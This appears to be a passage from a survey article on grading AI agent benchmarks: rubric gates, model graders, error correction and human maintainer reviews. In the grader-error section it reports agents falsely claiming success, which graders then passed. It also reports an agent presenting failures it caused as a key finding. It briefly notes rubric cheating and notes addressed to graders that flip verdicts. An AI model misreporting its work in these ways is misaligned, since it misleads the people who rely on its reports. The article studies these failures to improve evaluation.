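One of FrontierCode's tasks comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent has to create a helper called `LOG_WARNING()`, which prints to the standard error stream with the prefix "warning:", and then use it for every warning in the code. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but Opus 4.8's solution failed because a gate requires the whole message to go through the helper. If someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` prints, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new location.

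This is a false fail by SWE-bench's standard but a correct one by the maintainer's. The maintainer's objection is reasonable, since the helper is meant to be the single place that controls warnings. Making it a gate is more debatable. Many reviewers would leave a comment and merge after a two-minute fix, but FrontierCode gives the agent no chance to respond to comments.

The prompts are deliberately short, about a third of the length of SWE-Bench Pro's, so the agent has to infer such preferences from the codebase and some general guidelines. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can work out what a maintainer wants as well as whether it can build it. A gate is fair only if a good outside contributor could have inferred its requirement from the same material.

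### Testing the rubric before using it

A unit test gives each solution one of two verdicts, so its author can look at a solution, see that the verdict is wrong and fix the test. Rubric scores lie on a range, and two working solutions may deserve different ones. Lu and colleagues therefore compare solutions with each other and check that the better one scores higher. Their process goes as follows:

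1. The author goes through the criteria one by one and writes down the reason for each. Code checks whatever it can, and a model grader handles qualities such as readability.
2. The author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a solution that is wrong or incomplete. Devin also looks for ways to cheat the rubric.
3. The author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid.
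4. The author writes four distinct solutions meant to land at different points between 0 and 100%. If two of them come out level, the rubric can't separate work of that quality.
5. An experienced lead reviews the task, followed by a Cognition researcher. For a random subset, researchers also solve the task themselves.

Steps 2 and 3 check for false passes and false fails separately, which is better than running one reference solution. But the person who wrote the rubric also writes most of the solutions that test it. An author who sees only two good ways to fix a bug will write a rubric that accepts both, and testing it with those two fixes won't reveal a problem. Devin's attempts and the researchers' own solutions are more useful for finding such gaps because Devin and the researchers tend to solve bugs differently from the rubric's author.

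Lu and colleagues are inconsistent about how accurately FrontierCode scores work. In their opening summary, they report that its false-positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Later in the post, they apply the 81% to misclassification, which they define as false positives and false negatives together, and compare FrontierCode with "other leading benchmarks". If only the first claim is right, the figure doesn't measure how often FrontierCode rejects good work, an error that strict gates make more likely.

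### FrontierCode's scores, from launch to version 2.0

The launch results cover three nested sets: Extended (all 150 tasks), Main (the hardest 100) and Diamond (the hardest 50). Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every reasoning effort level and reported scores from the level with the best average. Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 37% on Extended, 16% on Main and 3.8% on Diamond.

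Because the sets are nested, subtraction gives the scores on the tasks in between. Assuming the same effort level was best on each set, Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50, while Kimi K2.6 scored 79% and 28%. Most of the difference between the two models came from the middle and hard tasks.

Version 1.1 changed the rules on internet use. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents may go online, but a run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution scores zero. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) lists Opus 4.8 at 46.5% on the Main set of version 1.1, up from 34.3% at launch. The model was the same, so the benchmark or the measure must have changed. The table labels its figures as pass rates, and part of the rise may be because pass rates are higher than scores.

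Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from late October, has harder tasks from 55% more projects. Compared with version 1.1, the average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines. Each model's best scores on the two versions were:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
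| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 45% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 48% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 60% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 11 points to 28. Harder tasks probably explain much of that, but adding gates also widens the gap, and version 2.0 has 43% more of them. Suppose a task goes from seven gates to ten and nothing else about the work changes. If a model clears each gate 95% of the time, independently, its pass rate would fall from 70% to 60%. At 88% per gate, the pass rate would fall from 41% to 28%, which is more than twice as large a drop in relative terms.

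Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should fix both. This can conflict with the scope limits, which penalise an agent for changing more than it needs to. A maintainer can sensibly decide how much to fix in a given task, but an agent that has seen neither rule has to guess whether to fix the neighbouring bug.

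The review for version 2.0 also found many faults in the projects' own code. The reference solution differs from the project's merged change in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version. In one case, an auditing agent found a security hole in the merged change. Benchmarks that use merged changes unedited presumably contain similar faults.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Lu and colleagues kept the tasks private to keep models from training on them. Cognition also sells a coding agent and trains its own coding models. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

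### How many criteria, and whose weights

A coarse criterion such as "the code is idiomatic" leaves most of the judgment to the grader. Splitting it into narrower criteria makes the verdicts easier to reproduce but ties the rubric more closely to the solutions its author had in mind. The right amount of detail depends on how the scores are combined. If a rubric averages 400 criteria in a tree, one poorly written criterion hardly affects the total, but if an agent must pass a particular criterion to pass the task, a flaw in that criterion can decide the result.

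*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 everyday tasks, 90 of them graded by rubric, with a median of 7.5 criteria per task, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. In one task, the agent works from contradictory files to pick a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and it must also name the files that settled the budget and the timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed in only 220. Another 518 attempts failed solely because the agent did not name the required files.

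If naming sources had not been a gate, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%. The criterion is fair, because the request asked for the sources and a user would need them to check the choice. But a reader who sees only the 26% could conclude that the agents can't plan a dinner, when most attempts planned it correctly and left out a file name. With nine equally weighted criteria, the 518 attempts that missed only this criterion would each have scored 0.89. Koc and colleagues count 87 such criteria across 77 of their tasks, so the same problem may affect much of the benchmark.

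Gates fit ShellBench's safety criteria much better. These make up 381 of its 721 criteria and include checks such as whether the agent kept private information out of an email. An assistant that chooses the right restaurant but leaks someone's medical details should not get eight-ninths of the credit. A rubric could gate the safety criteria and the choice of restaurant, and weight the sources.

The person who knows the work best, usually the paper's author or the project's maintainer, sets those weights. This gives the weights some authority, but it also means that each task reflects one or two people's priorities. Two maintainers of the same project might disagree about how much `LOG_WARNING()` should count. Benchmark designers can check how much such disagreements affect the results by recalculating the scores with equal weights or with a second expert's weights. If the ranking of agents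 changes, readers ought to know that it depends on the weights.

### Ideas the rubric did not foresee

A rubric's author can anticipate most ways to fix a bug, but anticipating every sensible criticism of a design is much harder. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such criticism, using proposals from large open-source projects, which discuss major changes in public before anyone writes the code. The agent gets the first draft of a proposal, the existing code and earlier proposals, and has to find the draft's flaws and suggest revisions. The rubric is based on what the project's experts said in the discussion that followed, which the agent never sees.

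One of the 58 tasks concerns Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across a cluster of computers. Some programs have several parts that only work if they all run at once. The proposal was meant to start these parts together, but it still assigned them one at a time and held each one's place until the rest were ready. If two programs each need all four of a cluster's graphics processors, each may get two and wait forever for the other two. The reviewers spotted this flaw, so an agent that spots it too earns credit.

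An agent might also raise a problem that no reviewer mentioned. It could be nonsense or something they all missed, and a grader can't tell which from the rubric. Hamblin and colleagues borrow a solution from research on search engines and leave such points unjudged, so they don't affect the score. Counting them as errors would penalize an agent for finding real problems that the reviewers overlooked.

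With no penalty at all, the best strategy would be to list every conceivable flaw. *SLR-Eval* therefore subtracts points for a suggestion that directly contradicts the experts' conclusions. This discourages only some guessing. Say an extra suggestion has probability $p$ of matching a criterion worth $w$ points and probability $r$ of contradicting one, at a cost of $d$. It raises the expected score whenever

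$$p\,w > r\,d$$

Suppose 5% of an agent's weakest suggestions match something in the rubric and 1% contradict something in it. If a match earns as many points as a contradiction loses, the agent raises its score by including them all. The other 94% don't affect the score, though a real maintainer would have to read them. Limiting the number of suggestions would remove most of the incentive to include weak ones.

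Negative points are milder than gates, because a serious error cancels only some of the credit for good work. This suits advice, where one bad suggestion among twenty does not ruin the other nineteen. A faulty patch is different, because the maintainer has to accept or reject it as a whole.

The weights in *SLR-Eval* again form a tree, grouped by topic, so that a deadlock counts for more than a missing statistic. The best of 23 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, scored 0.447. Of the 1,726 criteria, 35.6% were not met by any agent. A score of 1 means matching everything that a group of experts found, and an average discussion has 94 comments from 15 reviewers, so 0.447 does not imply less than half of an expert's ability. A single reviewer would presumably also score well below 1, and measuring that score would make the agents' scores much easier to interpret.

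### Combining code and judgment in one score

Most open-ended work has parts that code can check. If an agent has to analyse sales data and write a summary for a manager, a program can compare the totals, while the clarity of the summary needs a reader. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, assign each of their 233 tasks to code, to a model grader, or to both. In a mixed task the score is

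$$s = w_{\text{auto}}\, s_{\text{auto}} + w_{\text{judge}}\, s_{\text{judge}}, \qquad w_{\text{auto}} + w_{\text{judge}} = 1$$

Task designers fix the two weights when they build the task, so nobody can adjust them after seeing which agents do well. If the sales task gives the code check a weight of 0.6 and the summary rating a weight of 0.4, an agent with half the totals right and a summary rated 0.9 scores $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.66$.

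If the two parts are added, an agent can earn points for good prose even when its numbers are wrong. An agent that gets every total wrong but writes a flawless summary of them still scores 0.4. Multiplying the parts would give it 0, and FrontierCode's gates have the same effect when code checks correctness and a model grader only adds points for quality. Adding makes sense when each part is useful without the other, but a clear summary of wrong totals is not useful and may do more harm than a muddled one. Capping the model-graded share of a task's score, as *OSWORLD 2.0* does, limits the points such a summary can earn.

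Model graders can also award points for work that does not exist. In pilot runs, Liu and colleagues found positive scores for empty outputs, for missing files, and for trials in which the agent had done nothing of substance. They added an audit. Fixed rules flag suspicious scores, and a second model from a different family then reads the full transcript, the files, the rubric and the first grader's reasons. If it finds that the evidence does not support the score, the whole task gets 0:

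$$s_{\text{audit}} = (1 - h)\, s$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the second model rejects the score and 0 otherwise. The audit removed 143 positive scores from 9,218 trials, or 1.6% of all trials. The share is larger among trials that a model graded, since the audit skips tasks scored entirely by code. The audit can remove credit that an agent did not earn, but it cannot restore points if the first grader overlooks good work.

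## Language models as graders

Starace and colleagues found that an expert takes tens of hours to grade one attempt at replicating a PaperBench paper against its rubric, so they used a language model as the grader. Many other benchmarks of open-ended work do the same. The accuracy of the grades depends largely on which model is used, and partly on the evidence and the question it gets.

### From evidence to verdict

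PaperBench's grader handles each leaf of the rubric separately:

1. The evaluation harness selects the kinds of file that suit the leaf. If the leaf concerns code, the grader sees the source code. If it concerns results, the grader sees the log and output files from the rerun instead.
2. Submissions are often too long for the model to read at once, so it first ranks the files by relevance and keeps the top ten.
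3. The model receives the paper, the full rubric, the requirement in question and those files, and decides whether the submission meets the requirement. Its verdict then feeds into the tree's weighted average.

Grading one submission this way takes about 50 million tokens (word fragments) of input. Asking about the whole rubric at once would take far fewer, but Anthropic advises using a separate grader for each dimension of quality.

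A grader of web or phone agents typically sees the user's request, the agent's actions and one or more screenshots. Extra evidence does not always improve grading. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o mini the final screenshot of each web trial, and 64.5% of the trials it marked as successful were real successes. Adding a text description of the page lowered the figure to 62.1%. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that graders of phone agents were 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate with 48 screenshots from the whole trial than with only the last one. Spreading the same number of pixels over 192 tiny screenshots lowered accuracy.

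An evaluator can ask which of two pieces of work is better, instead of asking whether each one meets a criterion. This suits qualities such as clarity, which have no natural pass mark, but the better piece may still be inadequate.

A yes-or-no grade converts directly into a score, but a rating needs a cut-off. One grader in AgentRewardBench rates each trial from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as success. A rating scale also needs enough steps to separate the best answers. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had Claude Opus 5.5 rate 16 answers to each question. On a scale of 1 to 6, about ten answers tied for the top rating, and choosing among them at random gave a correct answer 67% of the time. On a scale of 1 to 100, only about two tied, and a random choice between them was correct 91% of the time.

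Designers also have to decide what happens when the grader is unsure. Anthropic recommends letting the grader answer "Unknown" so that it does not make something up. In ShellBench, Koc and colleagues count an ambiguous criterion as not passed, which can produce a false fail when evidence is missing. Qin and colleagues leave such items out of their checklist scores.

### Graders that inspect the work

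A plain grader has only the evidence in its prompt, while a grader that is itself an agent can open files and look for what it needs. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a grader and tested it on 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving images of a given resolution in a particular folder. For each requirement, the grader maps the project's files, locates the relevant ones, reads them, finds useful passages in the transcript if it has one, and gives a verdict.

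Zhuge and colleagues compared the grader's verdicts on work by OpenHands, a coding agent, with the consensus of three experts. Without tools, the grader agreed with the experts on 65% of requirements. Adding a map of the project raised agreement to 76%, letting the grader read files raised it to 82%, and letting it locate the right files raised it to 90%. The researchers removed the grader's memory of earlier verdicts because one wrong verdict led to others.

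When neither grader saw transcripts, the tool-using grader agreed with the experts on 84 to 90% of requirements across three coding agents, compared with 60 to 84% for a plain model grader. The plain grader's best result came from an agent that met only 22% of its requirements, so a grader that failed everything would have agreed with the experts on 78%. The tool-using grader cost about the same as the plain one ($30.58 against $29.63) but took two hours instead of 11 minutes, while the experts took 86.5 hours.

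Those programs were only a few hundred lines long, and the models are now old, but current benchmarks use the same idea. ShellBench's grader agent opens the finished files or the application and judges one criterion per turn, without seeing the reference answer.

### How often the verdicts match human labels

Most tests of graders measure precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the grader's passes that are real successes, and *recall* is the share of real successes that the grader passes. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of the grader's passes to real successes, so the grader inflates the score if the result is above 1 and deflates it if the result is below 1.

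For AgentRewardBench, six experts labelled 1,302 trials by four agents on five web benchmarks. Lù and colleagues then tested 12 model graders, and none reached 70% precision. Those graders are now outdated, and in November 2026 Subramanian tested newer models as graders on 292 of the trials. The table also includes three graders that Wang and colleagues tested with identical instructions on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks.

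| Trials | Grader | Precision | Recall | Passes reported per 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, full test set | GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Web, full test set | The benchmarks' own code | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| Web, 292 trials | Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 54.3% | 61 |
| Web, 292 trials | GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 80 |
| Web, 292 trials | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 39 |
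| Phone | GPT-5-mini | 86.9% | 93.6% | 108 |
| Phone | GPT-5.2 | 93.7% | 75.6% | 81 |
| Phone | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.2% | 93.6% | 117 |

On web tasks, model graders now err in the opposite direction. GPT-4o overstated success by about a fifth, while Opus 5.5 misses nearly half of the real successes, much as rigid code does. The size of the change is uncertain because the two sets of trials differ. It is also unclear whether the new graders are too strict or the 2025 labels are too generous.

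Opus 5.5 is nevertheless good at telling successes from failures. Given one successful and one failed trial, it assigns the successful one a higher probability of success 93% of the time. Its recall is low because it counts a trial as a pass only if that probability is above 50%, and it gives many real successes a lower one. An evaluator with some human labels could use them to choose a better cut-off.

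In the full phone study, nine graduate students labelled 931 trials by four agents. Wang and colleagues tested six grading methods with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The best combination was Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and 48 screenshots, and no elaborate method was significantly more accurate than that prompt on any model. Changing the grader moved agents by up to 13 places in the rankings. Balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of successes and failures that a grader recognises, was a good predictor of whether the grader would rank agents correctly (a correlation of 0.87), while precision alone was not (0.00).

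Starace and colleagues graded replication attempts on five papers by hand and compared their verdicts with those of model graders on each leaf of the rubric. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 0.83 on both precision and recall, at $66 per submission. The larger o1 reached 0.84, at $830. Even if a grader errs on one leaf in six, scattered errors largely cancel because a rubric averages hundreds of leaves, but consistent leniency would inflate the overall score.

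A simple agreement rate can make a grader look better than it is when most of the work is bad. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini agreed with people on 48 of 50 answers. It passed seven of the 50, one of them wrongly, and a grader that failed every answer would have agreed with people on 43.

Tests with planted faults can mislead in a similar way. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct trials and showed a small model only the request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, yet the model flagged 34 to 76% of the trials with those faults. It flagged the correct originals just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the correct originals from the rate on the faulty versions, which gives zero for these faults.

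### Where the errors come from

Graders often accept an agent's own account of its work. In one web trial, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then said it had succeeded, and GPT-4o passed it. In another, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened one from the first row, said it was the right one, and also passed.

The obvious remedy is to have the grader accept only tool results and file contents as evidence, as Qin and colleagues do. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, withholding the agent's reasoning altogether lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy as a grader by only 1.6 points and left Qwen2.5-VL's unchanged.

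The evidence that language models favor their own output when grading is weaker than commonly believed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had too little data to determine whether they do. Wang and colleagues tested two graders that each shared a model family with one of the agents. The Qwen grader's false-pass rate on its own family's failed trials was 8.8 percentage points lower than expected, and GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference.

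Evidence from two older graders doesn't rule out bias in others. ShellBench's grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also one of the models the benchmark ranks. It came third, 1.1 points behind the leader, so even a slight preference for its own answers could affect its place. Regrading a sample with another company's model would test for this.

Errors caused by answer order and length mainly affect comparisons between two answers. The 2023 study found that most graders favoured whichever answer came first. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports susceptibility to order of 52.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 9.6% for the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Subramanian's tests, swapping two answers changed 29.3% of Haiku 5.5's verdicts and 2.6% of Opus 5.5's. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 without reasoning was also 11.3 points lower when the more elaborate answer was the worse one than when it was the better one.

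Anthropic warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent verdicts. Instructions can also make a grader stricter. Wang and colleagues left very strict conditions out of their simple prompt because these tend to lower recall. With GPT-5-mini as the grader, accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.8% across the six methods, though the methods differ in evidence as well as wording.

Splitting a broad question into a checklist helps weak graders more than strong ones. In Subramanian's tests on instruction following, it raised the accuracy of four weaker models by 8 to 17 points but gave the five strongest no significant gain.

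The phone results in the table suggest that changing the grader model can shift a benchmark's scores. Moving from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 would cut the reported successes from 108 to 81 per 100 real ones, on the same trials and with the same instructions. The two models differ in size as well as age, so this comparison only approximates an ordinary update. A benchmark can keep using one version of its grader for as long as the provider offers it. After that, its maintainers have to regrade old transcripts with the new version to keep old and new scores comparable.

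### What better grading costs

Some of the most useful measurements used pairs of text answers rather than agent work, so the gains may be smaller on agent work. Several of these measurements concern *decision models* such as Jev, which output a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. Decision models cost little to run, but some of them reverse many verdicts when the work contains a note addressed to the grader.

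| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the grader reason first | GPT-5.6's accuracy rises from 84.4% to 93.4% | About twice the price | Subramanian |
| Supply a reference answer | Jev's accuracy rises from 82.3% to 91.4% | One extra call to a stronger model per question | Subramanian |
| Judge each pair in both orders | Order effects average out | Twice the calls | Subramanian |
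| Send only uncertain cases to a stronger model | Matches Opus 5.5 alone (91.7%) on one test, with 17% of cases sent on | 21% of the price of using Opus throughout | Subramanian |
| Combine six grading methods by vote | Three votes to pass: 90.0% precision, 93.3% recall. Five votes: 95.1% and 67.4% | Six gradings per trial | Wang and colleagues |
| Give the grader tools | Agreement on OpenHands' work rises from 60% to 90% | About 11 times as long | Zhuge and colleagues |

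Reference answers work best when a question has one right answer. On a broader test, reference answers lowered the accuracy of DReX-Max, one of the strongest decision models, from 87.0% to 81.8%. Voting mostly lets the evaluator choose between false passes and false fails. A benchmark that ranks agents needs a balance of the two, so three votes would suit it better than five.

### Correcting a pass rate for grader error

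If an evaluator knows how often a grader errs, arithmetic can remove the effect from an average score. Write $t$ for the grader's recall and $f$ for its false-pass rate, the share of bad work that it passes. The earlier formula for the reported score is then $s = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$, and solving it for the true success rate $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{s - f}{t - f}$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, an observed success rate of 48% corresponds to a true rate of $(0.48 - 0.2)/(0.9 - 0.2) = 40\%$. An agent that never succeeds would still score 20%.

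The division turns an error of one point in $s$ into an error of 1.4 points in $p$. If $t$ and $f$ are equal, as they were for the faults that Mohammadi's grader could not detect, the formula cannot be used because the verdicts contain no information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimate of performance, and notes that most evaluations either treat the grader's verdicts as correct or apply rough fixes.

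The correction also assumes that $t$ and $f$ are the same for every agent. Suppose two agents both succeed 40% of the time, but the second describes its failures more persuasively, which raises its false-pass rate from 0.2 to 0.3. The observed rates are 48% and 54%. Correcting both with $f = 0.2$ gives 40% and 48.6%, so the correction widens the second agent's false lead from 6 points to 8.6.

AgentRewardBench contains a similar case. On WebArena, experts put GPT-4o's success rate at 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's at 33.3%, but the GPT-4o grader reported 50.0% and 52.6%, reversing their order. The grader overstated Qwen2.5-VL's rate by 19.3 points and the other three agents' rates by 5.2 to 9.0. If it recognised 90% of real successes for every agent, its false-pass rate must have ranged from about 10% for Llama 3.3 to 34% for Qwen2.5-VL. Chance may explain some of that spread, since each agent had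 at most 100 trials. Applying the same error rates to every agent could not restore the experts' order, because the formula always gives the agent with the higher observed rate the higher corrected rate.

### Correction from a human-graded sample

A safer method is to have people regrade a random sample of each agent's trials and measure the grader's error on that agent directly. The corrected rate is

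$$\hat p = s_{\text{all}} + (h - m)$$

where $s_{\text{all}}$ is the grader's pass rate on all the trials, and $h$ and $m$ are the pass rates that people and the grader give the sample.

Suppose a model grades 2,000 trials and passes 48% of them. People regrade 100 of the trials and find 12 false passes and 4 false fails. The grader's pass rate on the sample is therefore 8 points too high, and subtracting 8 points from 48% gives a corrected rate of 40%. The standard error of the corrected rate, the typical size of its chance error, is about 4.0 points. An estimate from the 100 human labels alone would have a standard error of 4.9 points.

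That is a modest return on 2,000 model verdicts. If the model-graded set is very large and the evaluator gives the grader's verdicts the best possible weight, each human label becomes worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, this comes to 1.9. Subramanian's percentages imply 92 successes among the 292 web trials, from which $\rho^2$ for GPT-5.6 with reasoning is about 0.39. Its verdicts would make 100 human labels worth about 160.

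The saving has a strict limit when the grader is no better than the agent. Take an agent that succeeds on more than half of its trials, and a grader whose verdicts are wrong at least as often as the agent's work, which means on at least a share $1-p$ of trials. The most informative grader of this kind makes only false fails. Its correlation with the truth satisfies $\rho^2 = 1 - 1/(2p)$, so each human label is worth at most

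$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2} = 2p$$

labels, which is always less than 2 for an agent that sometimes fails. However many trials such a grader marks, it can't save half of the human labelling. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, 100 labels are worth at most 160, and if the grader's errors split evenly between false passes and false fails, they are worth only 116.

This limit applies to the accuracy of the grader's verdicts rather than to the model that produces them. A grader can be more accurate than an agent running on the same model, because checking work can be easier than doing it and because the grader may have a reference answer, a hidden test result or access to the finished files. The limit matters most for the strongest agents on open-ended tasks, where no better model is available and nobody has prepared an answer to check against.

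## Human graders, and how far automated scores agree with them

Comparing an automated grader with human labels only helps if the labels are good, and people who grade the same work often disagree. Their verdicts also depend on what they are asked to do. Some studies have people accept or reject the work, as a client would. Others have them mark it against a written standard, or compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. The same agent's report might be good enough for a client to accept, meet 80% of a written standard, and still lose to a professional's report.

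### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR's 2025 study found no agent-written patch ready to merge, but it was small. METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 programming tasks. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the patches, and the tasks were large, with human solutions averaging over 500 lines. In March 2026, METR published a bigger study of SWE-bench Verified, in which the human solutions to the sampled tasks averaged about 17 lines.

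METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human ones, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the AI patches.

Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. They did not know who had written a patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had progressed towards being mergeable. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly. Because each maintainer saw several patches for the same issue, METR checked whether earlier reviews made later ones harsher or more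 lenient, and found no sign of either.

The projects had merged all 47 human patches years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejected ones were probably close, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable. METR treats the 68% as the highest rate that good work can reach with these reviewers and divides every acceptance rate by it:

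$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share accepted}}{0.68}$$

A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. This adjustment is the earlier correction for grader error with a recall of 0.68 and a false-pass rate of zero, which means it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the same 34% would correspond to a true rate of 41%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%, which gives an adjusted rate between 43% and 63%. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

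On average, the models' pass rate on the automated tests was 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together these figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. It was about as large when METR counted as accepted any patch that was at least 80% of the way to mergeable.

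Maintainers rejected patches mainly for failing to fix the problem, breaking other code, or being poorly written, for example by being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. A patch that does not fix the problem is a false pass by SWE-bench's own standard, while a working but badly written patch is a false pass only if readers take the score to mean "ready to merge". The mix of reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted only a few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 and Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

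The evidence on progress over time is weaker. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches from 27 tasks, and they would have accepted a patch for only one task. The sample was small and not random. OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests in roughly 10% of the benchmark's tasks, so wrongly failed patches may be more common than in this sample.

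The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage because they got a single attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project normally runs on each proposed change. The newest models in the study are now more than a year old, and newer ones might do better.

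### Marking against an employer's standard

Epoch AI tests agents on its own work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. The idea began with its *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that staff had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get agents to do it. The agents failed all three.

The larger version began in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

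In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the score is the share of rubric items that the work meets, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the items the models met may have been the easy ones. On every task, the work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

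An expert reader can catch errors that automated checks can miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A program could confirm that the experiment ran and that the report contained a finding. But unless the rubric's author had anticipated this mistake, a grader would have to understand the experiment to see that the low token budget caused the failures.

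A second round followed in November, with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In October, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two tied on Epoch's own tasks.

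The hand grades contain information that the index lacks, but some of the 17 points could be luck. With only 11 tasks, a 62-point lead on each of three tasks would be enough to produce the whole gap. The tasks also come from a single employer, and other organisations may prefer different charts and research questions.

Epoch removes tasks that models can do. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks keeps the test useful for tracking what models can't yet do, but it lowers the average score, which therefore understates how much of Epoch's work a model can do.

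The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields and scores each by whether a client would accept the work, so a job that is 65% right gets no credit. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' post quoted acceptance rates of 2.5% for the best agent and 1.7% for GPT-5. Work below professional standard accounted for 45.6% of failures, and incomplete or malformed files for another 35.7%. These results date from GPT-5's time and are a poor guide to current agents, but they illustrate that an accept-or-reject score can be low even when agents already produce a good deal of partly usable work.

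### Blind comparison with a professional

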